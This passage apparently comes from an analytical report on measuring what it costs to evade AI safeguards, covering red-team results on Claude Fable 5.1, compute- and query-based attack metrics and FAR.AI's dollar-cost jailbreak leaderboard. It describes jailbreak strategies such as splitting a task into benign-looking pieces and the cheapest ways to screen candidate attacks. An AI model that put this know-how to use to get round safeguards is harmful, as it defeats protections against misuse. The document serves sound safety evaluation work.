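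The Amazon result would be scored differently depending on what the answers were compared with. A tester who compared them with Mythos 5's answers would probably count the requests as fulfilled, because the unsafeguarded model could hardly do much better on such an easy task. A tester who measured how much the answers added to what other models offer would score them close to zero. Both judgements can be correct because the testers are measuring different things, and Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that includes the second measure. On a cost curve, the finding would be an early step at most, with no sign that the attacker was close to the top.

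Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 99% figure applies to a known technique and doesn't measure how long someone would need to find a variation that works.

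At that point Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it expected someone to find one eventually. Anthropic also opened a programme through the bug-bounty company HackerOne for outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks.

### Claude Fable 5.1

By September 2026, some of the activity that had caused the dispute was allowed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the model lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, because this mostly helps defenders. The model still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Testers would therefore need to revise a request set written for Fable 5 before using it on Fable 5.1, or they would count permitted answers as evasions.

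Human testers at Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task required them to reproduce an attack on a publicly documented vulnerability. They found no universal jailbreak and did not complete any attack using Fable 5.1 alone. A second company, 10a Labs, used more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got no output that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

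The 74-hour test was short compared with the earlier programmes. By the calculation used above, finding no universal jailbreak in that time rules out only a rate higher than one per 25 hours. The thousands of hours spent on Fable 5 are also relevant because the two models' safeguards are similar, but Anthropic changed both the model and the classifiers in between.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was permitted use. In the other ten, the testers had divided a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Six of these produced no working attack. The other four did, but only with help from a second, less capable model, which supplied the most dangerous parts.

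Whether those four attacks should count depends on what the tester allows an attacker to use. If only Fable 5.1 is allowed, the count is zero. But a real attacker can use several models, and Clymer and colleagues' protocol would let red team members do so too. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, in which case the material from Fable 5.1 didn't help the testers. Giving the same tasks to the weaker model alone would test this. If it failed, the four attacks would belong on Fable 5.1's cost curve, even though the safeguards blocked every request that stated the real objective.

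## How is effort measured when attacks are automated?

A program can attack a model thousands of times and keep an exact log of every attempt. This removes most of the problems of counting human hours, but researchers still have to choose a unit, such as attempts or computation. The choice matters because an attempt with a gradient-based attack, which uses the model's internal calculations to improve the prompt, can take many times as much computation as an attempt with a ready-made template, which takes almost none.

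### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic a computer does when it runs a model, rather than in hours. Their risk-compute curve is a safeguard evasion cost curve that plots the share of requests fulfilled against the average computation spent per request.

The attack works on each request separately and stops at the first success or after a fixed number of steps. If tᵢ is the step at which request i first succeeds, and there are n requests, the risk after λ steps is

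R(λ) = (number of requests with tᵢ ≤ λ) / n.

Running a model with P parameters on k tokens takes about

2 × P × k operations,

one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A gradient-based attack also has to run the calculation backwards, which takes about twice as much again. C(λ) is the average number of operations spent per request by step λ, and the curve joins the points (C(λ), R(λ)). Two figures summarise it:

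- Computation to 50% risk is the value of C at which R reaches 0.5.
- Average efficiency is R/C averaged over the curve, or the risk an attacker gets per trillion operations.

Because the attack starts afresh on each request, the curve can't show the sudden jump that follows when a human attacker finds something reusable.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models from three open families with a template attack, an iterative attack and a gradient-based attack. They used the 200 requests in HarmBench and the 100 in JailbreakBench, two public request sets that partly overlap, and repeated every test ten times with different random seeds. No attack had more than ten steps. The table shows the computation needed to reach 50% risk on JailbreakBench, in trillions of operations, for nine of the models.

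| Model | Gradient-based | Iterative | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, before fine-tuning | 60.0 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 51.8 |
| after preference training | 482.9 | 88.6 | 37.1 |
| after reinforcement learning | 494.1 | 83.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 196.6 | 36.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 482.0 | 48.3 | 23.2 |
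| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 37.6 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, safety-trained | 233.3 | 59.1 | 29.4 |

The four Tulu3 rows are successive stages in training one model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, made it much harder to attack. The next two stages undid part of that improvement. In preference training, the model learns to favour the better of two answers, and the final stage rewards answers that a program can check. After supervised fine-tuning, the template attack worked on 51% of requests within ten steps; after the final stage, it worked on 88%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that the final stage did little to reinforce refusals.

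They also describe the last model as notably harder to attack with gradient-based methods than the one before it, because attacking it took 11 trillion more operations. The 95% margins of error on the two models' operation counts are 24 trillion and 20 trillion, so the results don't support that claim.

Safety training had mixed effects on Qwen3 4B. Under the gradient-based attack, the original model never reached 50% risk, while the safety-trained version reached it at 233 trillion operations. Under the iterative attack, the safety-trained version took more operations to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues explain the reversal by the training data: the model was trained against attacks in ordinary language, and gradient-based attacks produce strings that look nothing like it. On HarmBench, the two models' curves for the iterative attack cross, so even for a single attack type, which model is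 harder to break depends on how many operations the attacker uses. The effect of safety training also varied by subject. Under the template attack, risk rose more per operation for the safety-trained model than for the original on cybercrime and illegal activities.

An attacker who can choose will use the attack that takes the least effort, which is the template in every row of the table. With templates, the safety-trained Qwen3 takes about a fifth more effort to break than the original. The gradient-based attack reverses this order, but that matters only if something else blocks the templates.

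The "not reached" entries are censored results, and those for the gradient-based attack come from a very short test. Menon and Cheng (2026) gave the same attack 250 steps in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*.

The grading may also favour the iterative attack. A small language model judged each answer against the attacker's latest wording rather than the original request. In one published example, the attacker first asked about pirated files but, after nine rewrites, was asking how to share open-source software. The target model answered, and the judge recorded a success.

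### How much of the cost is the price of running the model?

The gradient-based attack takes 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, which Ehghaghi and colleagues consider strong protection. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each token takes 14 times as many operations. If the compute totals covered only the model under attack, the attacker would need 1.4 times as many tokens to break the larger model, and the rest of the increase would come from running a model of that size.

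The template results suggest that the totals include more than the target model's computation. The template attack's cost rose only 2.7-fold between the same two models. If the totals counted only the target's computation, the attack would have had to use about a fifth as many tokens on the larger model, even though it succeeded less often there.

An amount of computation that doesn't depend on the target would explain this, and the judge is the obvious candidate. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as adding up the computation of the target, the attacker's model and the judge. The judge has 8 billion parameters, so each token it processes takes 16 times as much computation as a token on the half-billion-parameter target.

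The published token limits seem at first to rule this out. The judge's instructions take roughly 250 tokens. It can also read up to 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the answer, and write up to 64 tokens, which makes about 940 tokens in total. One such call would cost

2 × 8 billion × 940 ≈ 15 trillion operations,

nearly twice the 8.5 trillion reported for breaking the smallest model with templates. But most calls would be shorter than the maximum. If more than half of the requests succeeded on the first step, the 50% mark could also fall partway between zero and the first point on the curve, at less than the cost of a full step. The judge is therefore probably included, in which case most of the 8.5 trillion is the price of grading the answers. A real attacker could read the answers instead.

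Including the judge changes the explanation for the 20-fold rise. After ten steps, the gradient-based attack had succeeded on 98% of requests to the smallest model and 67% to the largest. If each step had the same chance of success, those chances would be

1 − 0.02^(1/10) = 32% and 1 − 0.33^(1/10) = 10.5%.

The attack would then need about three times as many steps on the larger model, and each step would cost about 6.4 times as much. This estimate is rough because some requests are easier than others. By this estimate, the larger model is harder to attack, but the higher price of running it raises the cost of the attack more than the extra steps do. Publishing the number of steps, with separate totals for target, attacker and judge, would make such guesswork unnecessary.

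The amounts of computation are also tiny. A modern data-centre processor can do hundreds of trillions of operations per second, so even the largest entry in the table would take seconds at full speed, and perhaps minutes in practice. A 20-fold rise from that level won't deter anyone who can run the attack.

Measuring an attacker's effort in computation is more informative when researchers measure the defender's effort the same way. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) studied models that classify text, for example as spam. It compared the computation used to train a model to resist attacks with the computation an attacker then needed to succeed 2% of the time. If the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could less than double its own and keep the same success rate. This was true at every model size tested, although the trend suggested that defenders might gain the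 advantage with larger models.

### Counting queries

Outsiders can't measure how much computation a closed model uses because they don't know its size, so He and colleagues count target calls, the answers the attacked model generates. Every attack on a closed model needs these calls, and anyone can count them. They are also the resource a company can restrict, since each call uses up part of a quota and gives the company another chance to notice the attack and suspend the account. Two attacks that use the same amount of computation can differ greatly in how much quota they use and how many chances they give the company to notice them.

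Which of two attacks ranks higher can depend on the number of calls allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, with five calls per request, an iterative attack got 60.5% of requests fulfilled, compared with 43.5% for an attack that samples random variations. With 100 calls, the random attack got 96.0% fulfilled and the iterative attack 91.5%.

Counting calls is also an incomplete measure, because an attacker can do most of the work without calling the target model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient-based attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and then used them on Qwen3 8B, which fulfilled 15% of the HarmBench requests and 6% of those in JailbreakBench. A count of calls to Qwen3 8B would leave out the computation that produced the attacks. For the same reason, He and colleagues count calls to the attacker's own model separately.

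Budgets are harder to match for conversational attacks because an attacker may add turns, retry a refused turn or start again with a new plan, and each of these is another chance to succeed. *MT-JailBench* (2026) limited each of several such attacks to three retries per turn, no restarts and ten interactions in total. The attacks differed widely in how much they depended on larger budgets, so comparing them under their usual settings partly measures how long their designers let them search.

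The best practice is to keep all the raw counts, so that readers can use the unit that matches the attacker they are worried about. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox with 12 attack algorithms, records queries, time and floating-point operations for each run.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Full curves are hard to rank, so researchers often want one number that combines success with effort. One option is the budget per success, which is the average effort per request divided by the success rate. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a defence against conversational attacks. If the attacker never gets a request fulfilled, that request counts as having used the whole permitted budget.

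Menon and Cheng propose a cost-aware success rate, which keeps the usual scale from 0 to 100% but takes a little off for slow successes. Let K be the number of calls after the first, and N the most extra calls allowed. A successful request scores

1 − c × (K/N)²,

and a failed one scores zero. The final figure is the average over all requests. Menon and Cheng set c at 0.2, so a success on the last permitted call still scores 0.8.

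A hypothetical example shows how the two measures differ. An attack on five requests succeeds on four of them, at calls 1, 2, 3 and 15 respectively, and never succeeds on the fifth.

| Calls allowed per request | Success rate | Average calls | Calls per success | Cost-aware success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 3.2 | 5.33 | 58.8% |
| 20 | 80% | 8.2 | 10.25 | 77.8% |
| 100 | 80% | 24.2 | 30.25 | 79.9% |

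Raising only the tester's limit, from 20 calls to 100, produces no new successes. The safeguards nevertheless look much stronger by budget per success, which nearly triples, and slightly weaker by the cost-aware rate, which rises slightly.

#### Why the limit affects the budget per success

The budget per success has two parts. If p is the success rate, then

budget per success = average cost of a success + ((1 − p)/p) × average cost of a failure.

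This is 5.25 + 0.25 × 20 = 10.25 with a limit of 20 calls, and 5.25 + 0.25 × 100 = 30.25 with a limit of 100. The single failed request accounts for nearly half of the first total and more than four-fifths of the second.

The limit on calls doesn't affect the budget per success if every call has the same independent chance q of success. The number of calls needed then follows a geometric distribution, which *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses as a simple starting point for modeling repeated sampling from one prompt. With a limit of B calls, the success rate is 1 − (1 − q)^B and the average number of calls is that rate divided by q, so the budget per success is always 1/q. If a tester finds that the budget per success changes with the limit by more than chance would explain, some requests must be harder than others or the attack must become less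 effective as it goes on.

Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms faced this problem years ago. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) calculate how long an algorithm would take if it restarted after every failed run, which gives the same formula. They warn that the result may depend heavily on when failed runs are stopped, and that it is harder to interpret if the test problems aren't equally difficult. The second warning is especially relevant to harmful requests, because an attacker who gives up on one request and tries another isn't restarting on the same problem. If the second request succeeds, the attacker still lacks the answer to the first.

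Miah and colleagues' largest result shows how fragile the measure is when successes are rare. Their defence makes the model assess the user's intentions before each reply. They divide the budget per success with the defence by the budget per success without it, and for one attack this ratio was 122. The defence had reduced the attack's success rate from 86.7% to 1.7% of 120 requests, so the ratio is based on only two successes. With an earlier version of the defence, three requests succeeded and the ratio was 83.

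The defence clearly worked against this attack, but "122 times" is far too precise. With two successes in 120, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.9%, which alone would allow a multiplier anywhere between roughly 35 and 1,000. The multiplier also depends on the limit of six attempts per request. If the test had allowed twelve without any further successes on either model, the multiplier would have been about 180.

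Timm and colleagues express the same kind of ratio in money, dividing the total spent on a model by the number of jailbreaks found.

#### Why the cost-aware rate hardly registers cost

The cost-aware rate has the opposite weakness, because it can make a large difference in effort look small. If one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth of ten, the budget per success is 1 for the first model and 10 for the second, but their cost-aware rates are 100% and 80%.

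The discount also depends on the limit. In the invented dataset, the success on the fifteenth call loses 0.109 points when the limit is 20 calls and 0.004 when it is 100. Comparing attacks with different limits is therefore unsafe. Menon and Cheng allowed their gradient-based attack 250 steps and their iterative attack 20. A gradient-based success after 125 steps would score 0.95, while an iterative success after 20 would score 0.80.

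In Menon and Cheng's results, the cost-aware success rate adds no information to the ordinary success rate for the iterative attack. The ordinary rates on three models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and the cost-aware rates were each exactly 0.8 times as high, at 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Every run used all 20 steps, so every success got the maximum discount. For the gradient-based attack, Menon and Cheng counted calls up to the step that scored best on the attack's internal measure, which may not be the step at which the model first complied.

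A larger c would make slow successes count for less, but the method gives no way to choose c. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the ordinary success rate alongside their own so readers can see the size of the discount.

#### Fixing the target

Talokar and colleagues' area under the discovery curve is a third option, and it gives credit for every early success. In the invented dataset, it is 12.6 out of a possible 20 (63%) with the lower of the two larger limits and 76.6 out of 100 (77%) with the higher, so it is also comparable only between tests with the same limit.

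Hansen and colleagues prefer to fix a target and measure the effort needed to reach it, because "twice as fast" then has a clear meaning. Computation to 50% risk is a measure of this kind. In the invented dataset, the attack has fulfilled at least half of the requests by the third call, whether the limit is 5, 20 or 100. However, the measure doesn't reflect what happens after the target is reached, so it would be the same if the request that took 15 calls had taken four. Reporting the effort for several targets, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of requests, recovers much of that information.

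## What does it cost in dollars to find an attack that works on most requests?

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard measures the dollar cost of finding one jailbreak that is universal, by FAR.AI's 75% standard, for a single domain. Each figure is therefore a single point high on a safeguard evasion cost curve. It includes what the model's provider charges for the search, but not the attacker's working time or the cost of building the tools.

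### The pool of attacks

Timm and colleagues began with 67 known techniques, most of which they adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. An attack usually combines several techniques, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team tested 1,500 of them. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red team member picked the other 500, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice.

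All 1,500 attacks are static. The team left out adaptive attacks, which can do better against strong safeguards, because searching for attacks separately against every target would have cost too much.

Even with static attacks, running every combination on all 360 requests against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. The team avoided most of these by testing in three stages, with 8, 24 and 72 requests per domain. The first stage took 240,000 attempts, and each attack then continued only against the models and domains where it had passed. For example, if an attack worked only on chemistry requests to Grok, the team tested it only on more chemistry requests to Grok.

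| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model, but they were still about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The leaderboard's dollar figures are for random search, so they leave out the advantage of knowing which techniques work.

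### The headline averages

FAR.AI calculated its best-known figures by dividing the total spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The average was $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Multiplying the average cost per jailbreak by the number of jailbreaks found implies that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Gemini's average is 4.8 times Grok's because the search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks on Grok and cost 1.4 times as much on Gemini. Only the difference in jailbreaks found reflects how well the safeguards worked.

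Gemini's average cost is also uncertain because it is based on 18 successes. If the attacks are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's success rate is 1.1% to 2.8%, which corresponds to an average cost of about $180 to $440. The same calculation for Grok gives $46 to $74.

The average cost per jailbreak can be lower for one domain than for the whole model, because one jailbreak can work in several domains. Suppose a team spends $1,000 on each of five domains and finds 50 jailbreaks that each work in two domains. The average for the model is $5,000 / 50 = $100. If the jailbreaks are spread evenly, 20 work in each domain, so the average for a domain is $1,000 / 20 = $50. Similarly, Grok's average is $58 overall but $24 in cyber, its cheapest domain.

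A jailbreak needs to work in only one domain to count towards the $58 average, and none of the jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5 was universal in biology. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the result by describing an attack that works across every domain tested.

### Building the cost formula

Timm and colleagues also calculate what it would cost an attacker to find one universal jailbreak for a chosen domain. Their imagined attacker takes candidates from the pool in random order and screens each on eight requests, as FAR.AI did. If a candidate passes, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops searching when a candidate clears the 75% bar. The expected cost is

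cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × near-duplicate factor.

**Price per attempt.** This is the average number of tokens in an attempt, multiplied by what the provider charges for them.

**Attempts per candidate.** Every candidate gets the eight-request screen, and those that pass get 95 more requests. If s is the average chance of passing the screen, the expected number of attempts is

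8 + s × (103 − 8).

This comes to 12.75 when 5% of candidates pass, and would be 103 without the screen. The longer test is hypothetical because FAR.AI's request set is too small for it.

**Candidates tried.** If 10 of 1,000 candidates are sure to pass both the screen and the longer test, an attacker will try about 100 before finding one. Most candidates only have some chance of passing, so each gets a weight equal to its chance of passing the screen times its chance of passing the longer test. The expected number tried is the size of the pool divided by the sum of these weights.

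Before calculating the chance of passing the longer test, Timm and colleagues adjust each candidate's measured success rate. A rate of 50% or less becomes zero and a rate of 90% or more becomes 100%, with a sloping scale in between. The resulting weight is about 0.96 for a candidate that worked on 80% of requests, about 0.36 for one that worked on 75%, and almost zero for one that worked on 70%. A jailbreak that barely meets the leaderboard's bar therefore counts as a full success in the headline average but as about a third of one under this method.

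**Near-duplicate factor.** Ten successful attacks may all be versions of one idea. Timm and colleagues measure how similar two attacks are by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, after removing any technique common to the whole pool. If n equally good attacks have an average overlap of ρ, the factor works out as

1 + (n − 1) × ρ.

For ten attacks with an average overlap of one-ninth, the factor is 2.

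In an invented example, a pool has 1,000 candidates with a total weight of 10. Each candidate takes 12.75 attempts on average, each attempt costs $0.05, and the near-duplicate factor is 2. The cost is

$0.05 × 12.75 × (1,000 / 10) × 2 = $127.50,

or about $128.

The near-duplicate factor is the most questionable part of the formula because it shouldn't apply to an attacker who draws candidates at random. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated ideas because they are clustered together. But an attacker drawing at random needs the same number of tries on average to reach the first success, whether or not the successes resemble each other, so the expected cost for that attacker in the example is $64.

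The factor also means that the cost depends only weakly on the number of successes. If the pool had 20 equally good attacks instead of ten, with the same average overlap and all else equal, the factor would rise to 3.1 and the cost would fall only from $128 to $99. The correction is more useful for judging how exposed a model is, because a developer might block ten versions of one idea with a single patch.

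### Costs by model and domain

The formula gives these costs for a universal jailbreak in each domain:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

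Biology is the exception for the two weaker models. Even without a jailbreak, their providers' systems blocked most biology requests before the model generated anything, including 97% of the technical ones for Gemini and 81% for Grok. Neither provider's system blocked any cyber requests this way. Strict grading of the biology answers may also have hidden some successes.

The share of plain requests a system blocks doesn't reliably predict the cost of a jailbreak. Grok's system blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests and none of the plain explosives requests, yet a jailbreak cost less for chemistry.

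The formula and the averages point to different domains as Grok's weakest. Cyber has the lowest average cost, at $24, but the second-highest cost by the formula, at $206, after biology. If FAR.AI's spending was spread evenly over the domains, an average of $24 implies about 30 universal cyber jailbreaks. Large numbers of similar attacks lower the average but, as in the invented example, lower the formula's corrected cost much less. Partial weights for attacks near the bar may also explain some of the gap. The averages are the better measure of which domain yields working attacks most cheaply.

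Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost without screening. An attacker who gave every candidate the full 103-request test would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini outside biology, roughly five to eleven times as much as an attacker who screens candidates.

### What no successes in 1,000 attempts can show

The ">$14,200" entries are censored because random search found no universal jailbreak in those cells. Timm and colleagues therefore estimate how common such jailbreaks could be without the search finding one.

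Let f be the share of all combinations that are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random combinations all fail is (1 − f)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 3/1000 = 0.3%.

If the true share were higher than 0.3%, a search this long would have had a better than 95% chance of finding at least one. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a success. In the cost formula, Timm and colleagues replace the total weight, which would otherwise be close to zero, with 3. The attacker then has to try about 334 candidates on average.

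This leaves room for many jailbreaks, since 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, half of all attackers would find one within 231 tries, and one in twenty would within 17. Timm and colleagues write that an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200, but a bound of this kind applies to the average spend, not to every attacker.

It also applies only to random search in this pool. The 500 expert-chosen attacks also failed against Claude and GPT, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't be added to the 1,000 in the calculation. On Gemini, an expert's choices raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 1.8% to 46%, so a low rate under random search is weak evidence about what an expert could do.

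In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave says his team takes on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the strongest models. At an assumed $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000 in labour, which the leaderboard doesn't count. The $14,200 is therefore not an estimate of what an expert would spend, which could be more or less.

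#### Why is every bound the same?

All 12 censored cells have the same bound. The formula should produce different bounds, because providers charge different prices, models use different numbers of tokens, and candidates pass the screen at different rates. Timm and colleagues don't explain why the bounds are identical.

The bound also hardly changes with the attacker's method. It is $13,900 with a one-request screen, and $14,200 with either a 30-request screen or no screen, where every candidate gets the full test. But if almost every candidate fails the screen, a 30-request screen should cost about 30 times as much as a one-request screen.

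The cost per attempt gives a rough check on the published bound for Gemini in biology. Random search on Gemini cost about $5,000 and took at least 40,000 attempts in the first stage, so an attempt cost at most 12.5 cents on average. At that rate, screening 334 candidates with eight attempts each would cost about $334 if none passed. Giving all of them the full 103-request test would cost about $4,300. Using the whole pool of 1,500 attacks would raise that to about $6,400, which is still less than half the published bound.

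FAR.AI may have used the same price for every cell and assumed that nearly all candidates would get the full test. That would produce identical bounds that barely depend on the screen, but the published method doesn't describe such a calculation. Until FAR.AI explains its dollar limit, the 0.3% limit on the frequency of universal jailbreaks is better supported.

### Why a better jailbreak can cost less

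In FAR.AI's calculation, the cost of finding a jailbreak falls as the required success rate rises, although one would expect a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests to cost more than one that works on 60%.

The cause is the length of the confirmation test. With a margin of ten percentage points, Timm and colleagues' sample-size formula gives 142 requests for a bar of 60%, 103 for 75% and 25 for 90%. Success rates near 100% vary less from sample to sample, so the test needs fewer requests.

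A higher bar also excludes some candidates, which should lengthen the search. But the formula treats candidates that succeed at least 90% of the time as perfectly reliable, so they keep their full weight at every bar. If all the weight in the earlier $128 example came from such candidates, raising the bar from 60% to 90% would reduce the attempts per candidate from 14.7 to 8.85 and the cost from $147 to about $89.

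A real attacker who needs only 60% could avoid this extra expense by using the shorter, stricter 90% test and paying $89, since any attack that passes it is almost certainly good enough. The cost is higher at the lower bar because of the attacker's testing procedure, not the safeguards. The difference would disappear if FAR.AI kept the number of confirmation requests fixed while changing the bar.

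### The provider's prices

The dollar cost also depends on what a provider charges. If the provider in the $128 example halved its price to 2.5 cents per attempt, the cost of a jailbreak would fall to $64 with no change in the safeguards. A price rise would make the model look more secure.

Each attempt also costs more when the model generates more text. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings, which it expected to make them harder to jailbreak. The extra reasoning uses more tokens, so it raises the cost of each attempt even when it doesn't stop the attack.

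Effective safeguards can make an attempt cheaper. In the test without jailbreaks, Claude Fable 5's system blocked every request before the model generated an answer. A blocked request uses few or no output tokens, so an attacker may pay less for it than for a long reply from a model with weaker safeguards.

Publishing the number of attempts beside the dollar cost would separate these effects. The invented example takes 12.75 × 100 × 2 = 2,550 attempts after the near-duplicate correction, whatever the provider charges. Readers could then apply current prices and compare results from before and after a price change.

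### How far can the settings move the results?

Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs, changing one setting at a time. The size of the screen affected the costs most. The table gives the median cost over the five domains.

| Requests in the screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (FAR.AI's choice) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

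Screening candidate attacks on only a few requests saves money, because a longer screen keeps testing weak candidates that those few would have ruled out. FAR.AI's choice of eight requests isn't the cheapest, so even an attacker limited to random search could pay less than the published costs.

The pass mark for the screen had a smaller effect. Lowering it from 50% to 10% roughly doubled the costs, because more weak candidates went on to the expensive test. Raising it to 75% cut them to $120 for Grok and $325 for Gemini, but at 85% Gemini's cost rose to $414.

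Costs also grew roughly in proportion to the number of requests in the confirmation test. Timm and colleagues varied this number from 21, for a margin of 20 percentage points, to 441, for a margin of five points. Changing the scale that adjusts measured success rates made almost no difference to costs.

The order of the models stayed the same throughout. Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini came next, and Claude and GPT stayed at the bound. Across all the screen settings, Gemini's median cost was 2.3 to 3.6 times Grok's, while Grok's own cost varied almost eightfold. Timm and colleagues conclude that the ranking is more robust than the dollar amounts, which they describe as a relative comparison rather than an absolute price for attackers without FAR.AI's tools.

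That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to FAR.AI's cost labels. FAR.AI calls safeguards "weak" if a jailbreak costs less than $500 and "moderate" if it costs between $500 and $5,000. Gemini's safeguards are weak by this standard because the median cost is $393, but with a 20-request screen the median would be $667 and the same safeguards would be moderate. The ranking also doesn't separate Claude from GPT, since neither has a measured cost.

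The expert-chosen attacks provide some evidence on whether different attacks would produce a different ranking, which changing the formula's settings can't show. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of expert-chosen and random attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both kinds of attack worked best on largely the same combinations. However, both used the same 67 techniques, which makes agreement more likely.

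F5 Labs, part of the security company F5, provides a more independent comparison. It scores models using its own set of attacks, and higher scores mean better security. In August 2026, Anthropic's models took the top four places and Grok 4.5 came last with 45.20. These results support the broad ranking, but not the size of the gap in dollars.

The ranking can change quickly when developers release new models. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks the newer Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93.31. FAR.AI tested its four leaderboard models in June and July 2026 and has promised to add new ones as they come out. It also plans a section for open-weight models. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the team has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

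Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more recent models but measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance for chemical misuse was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These percentages can't be converted into dollar figures like FAR.AI's, because an attacker might get occasional answers from either model without ever finding one attack that works on 75% of requests.

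## Why is it hard to compare evasion costs across safeguard designs?

No single unit of effort covers every kind of safeguard, and even success rates are hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer depend on apples-to-oranges comparisons or measurements with low validity. Comparisons that also include effort can go wrong in more ways.

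### What each design makes an attacker spend

The table shows how well the four common units of effort capture the cost of each kind of safeguard.

| Safeguard | What the attacker spends | Hours | Queries | Computation | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Attempts | Captured | Captured | Captured if the attack is automated | Captured, at current prices |
| Classifiers | Attempts and the risk of detection | Attempts only | Attempts only | Attempts only | Attempts only |
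| Bans and identity checks | Accounts | Only if testers add the time to replace an account | Missed | Missed | Only if testers add the price of an account |
| Fast patching | Repeated discovery | Only if the test spans several patches | Only if the test spans several patches | Only if the test spans several patches | Only if the test spans several patches |

Hours come closest to a common unit because a tester can convert a lost account into the time needed to replace it. Computation covers the least because it leaves out human effort. A dollar figure can include almost anything, but it changes when a provider changes its prices.

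None of the units measures the risk of detection. Suppose two attackers each send 1,000 queries, and the classifiers flag 2% of the first attacker's queries and 40% of the second's. The developer has 20 warnings about the first attacker and 400 about the second. Testers can show this difference by publishing the number of flagged queries alongside the total.

Some safeguards work only when they can see a user's whole history. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a detector that reads a user's most suspicious requests together. With one language model as the judge, the detector's score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for whole histories, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A test that sends every request from a fresh account would show no benefit from such a detector.

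A developer can also raise the price of an attack without changing the model. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. This raises the dollar cost of buying a jailbreak but doesn't change the hours needed to find one.

### One-off and recurring costs

Some safeguards may take effort to break only once, while others take new effort for every request. In a hypothetical example, design A takes 20 hours to break, after which the same jailbreak works on every request with no further effort. Design B has no reusable weakness, and each request takes one hour.

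| What the attackers want | Hours on A | Hours on B |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 5 answers | 20 | 5 |
| One person, 20 answers | 20 | 20 |
| One person, 200 answers | 20 | 200 |
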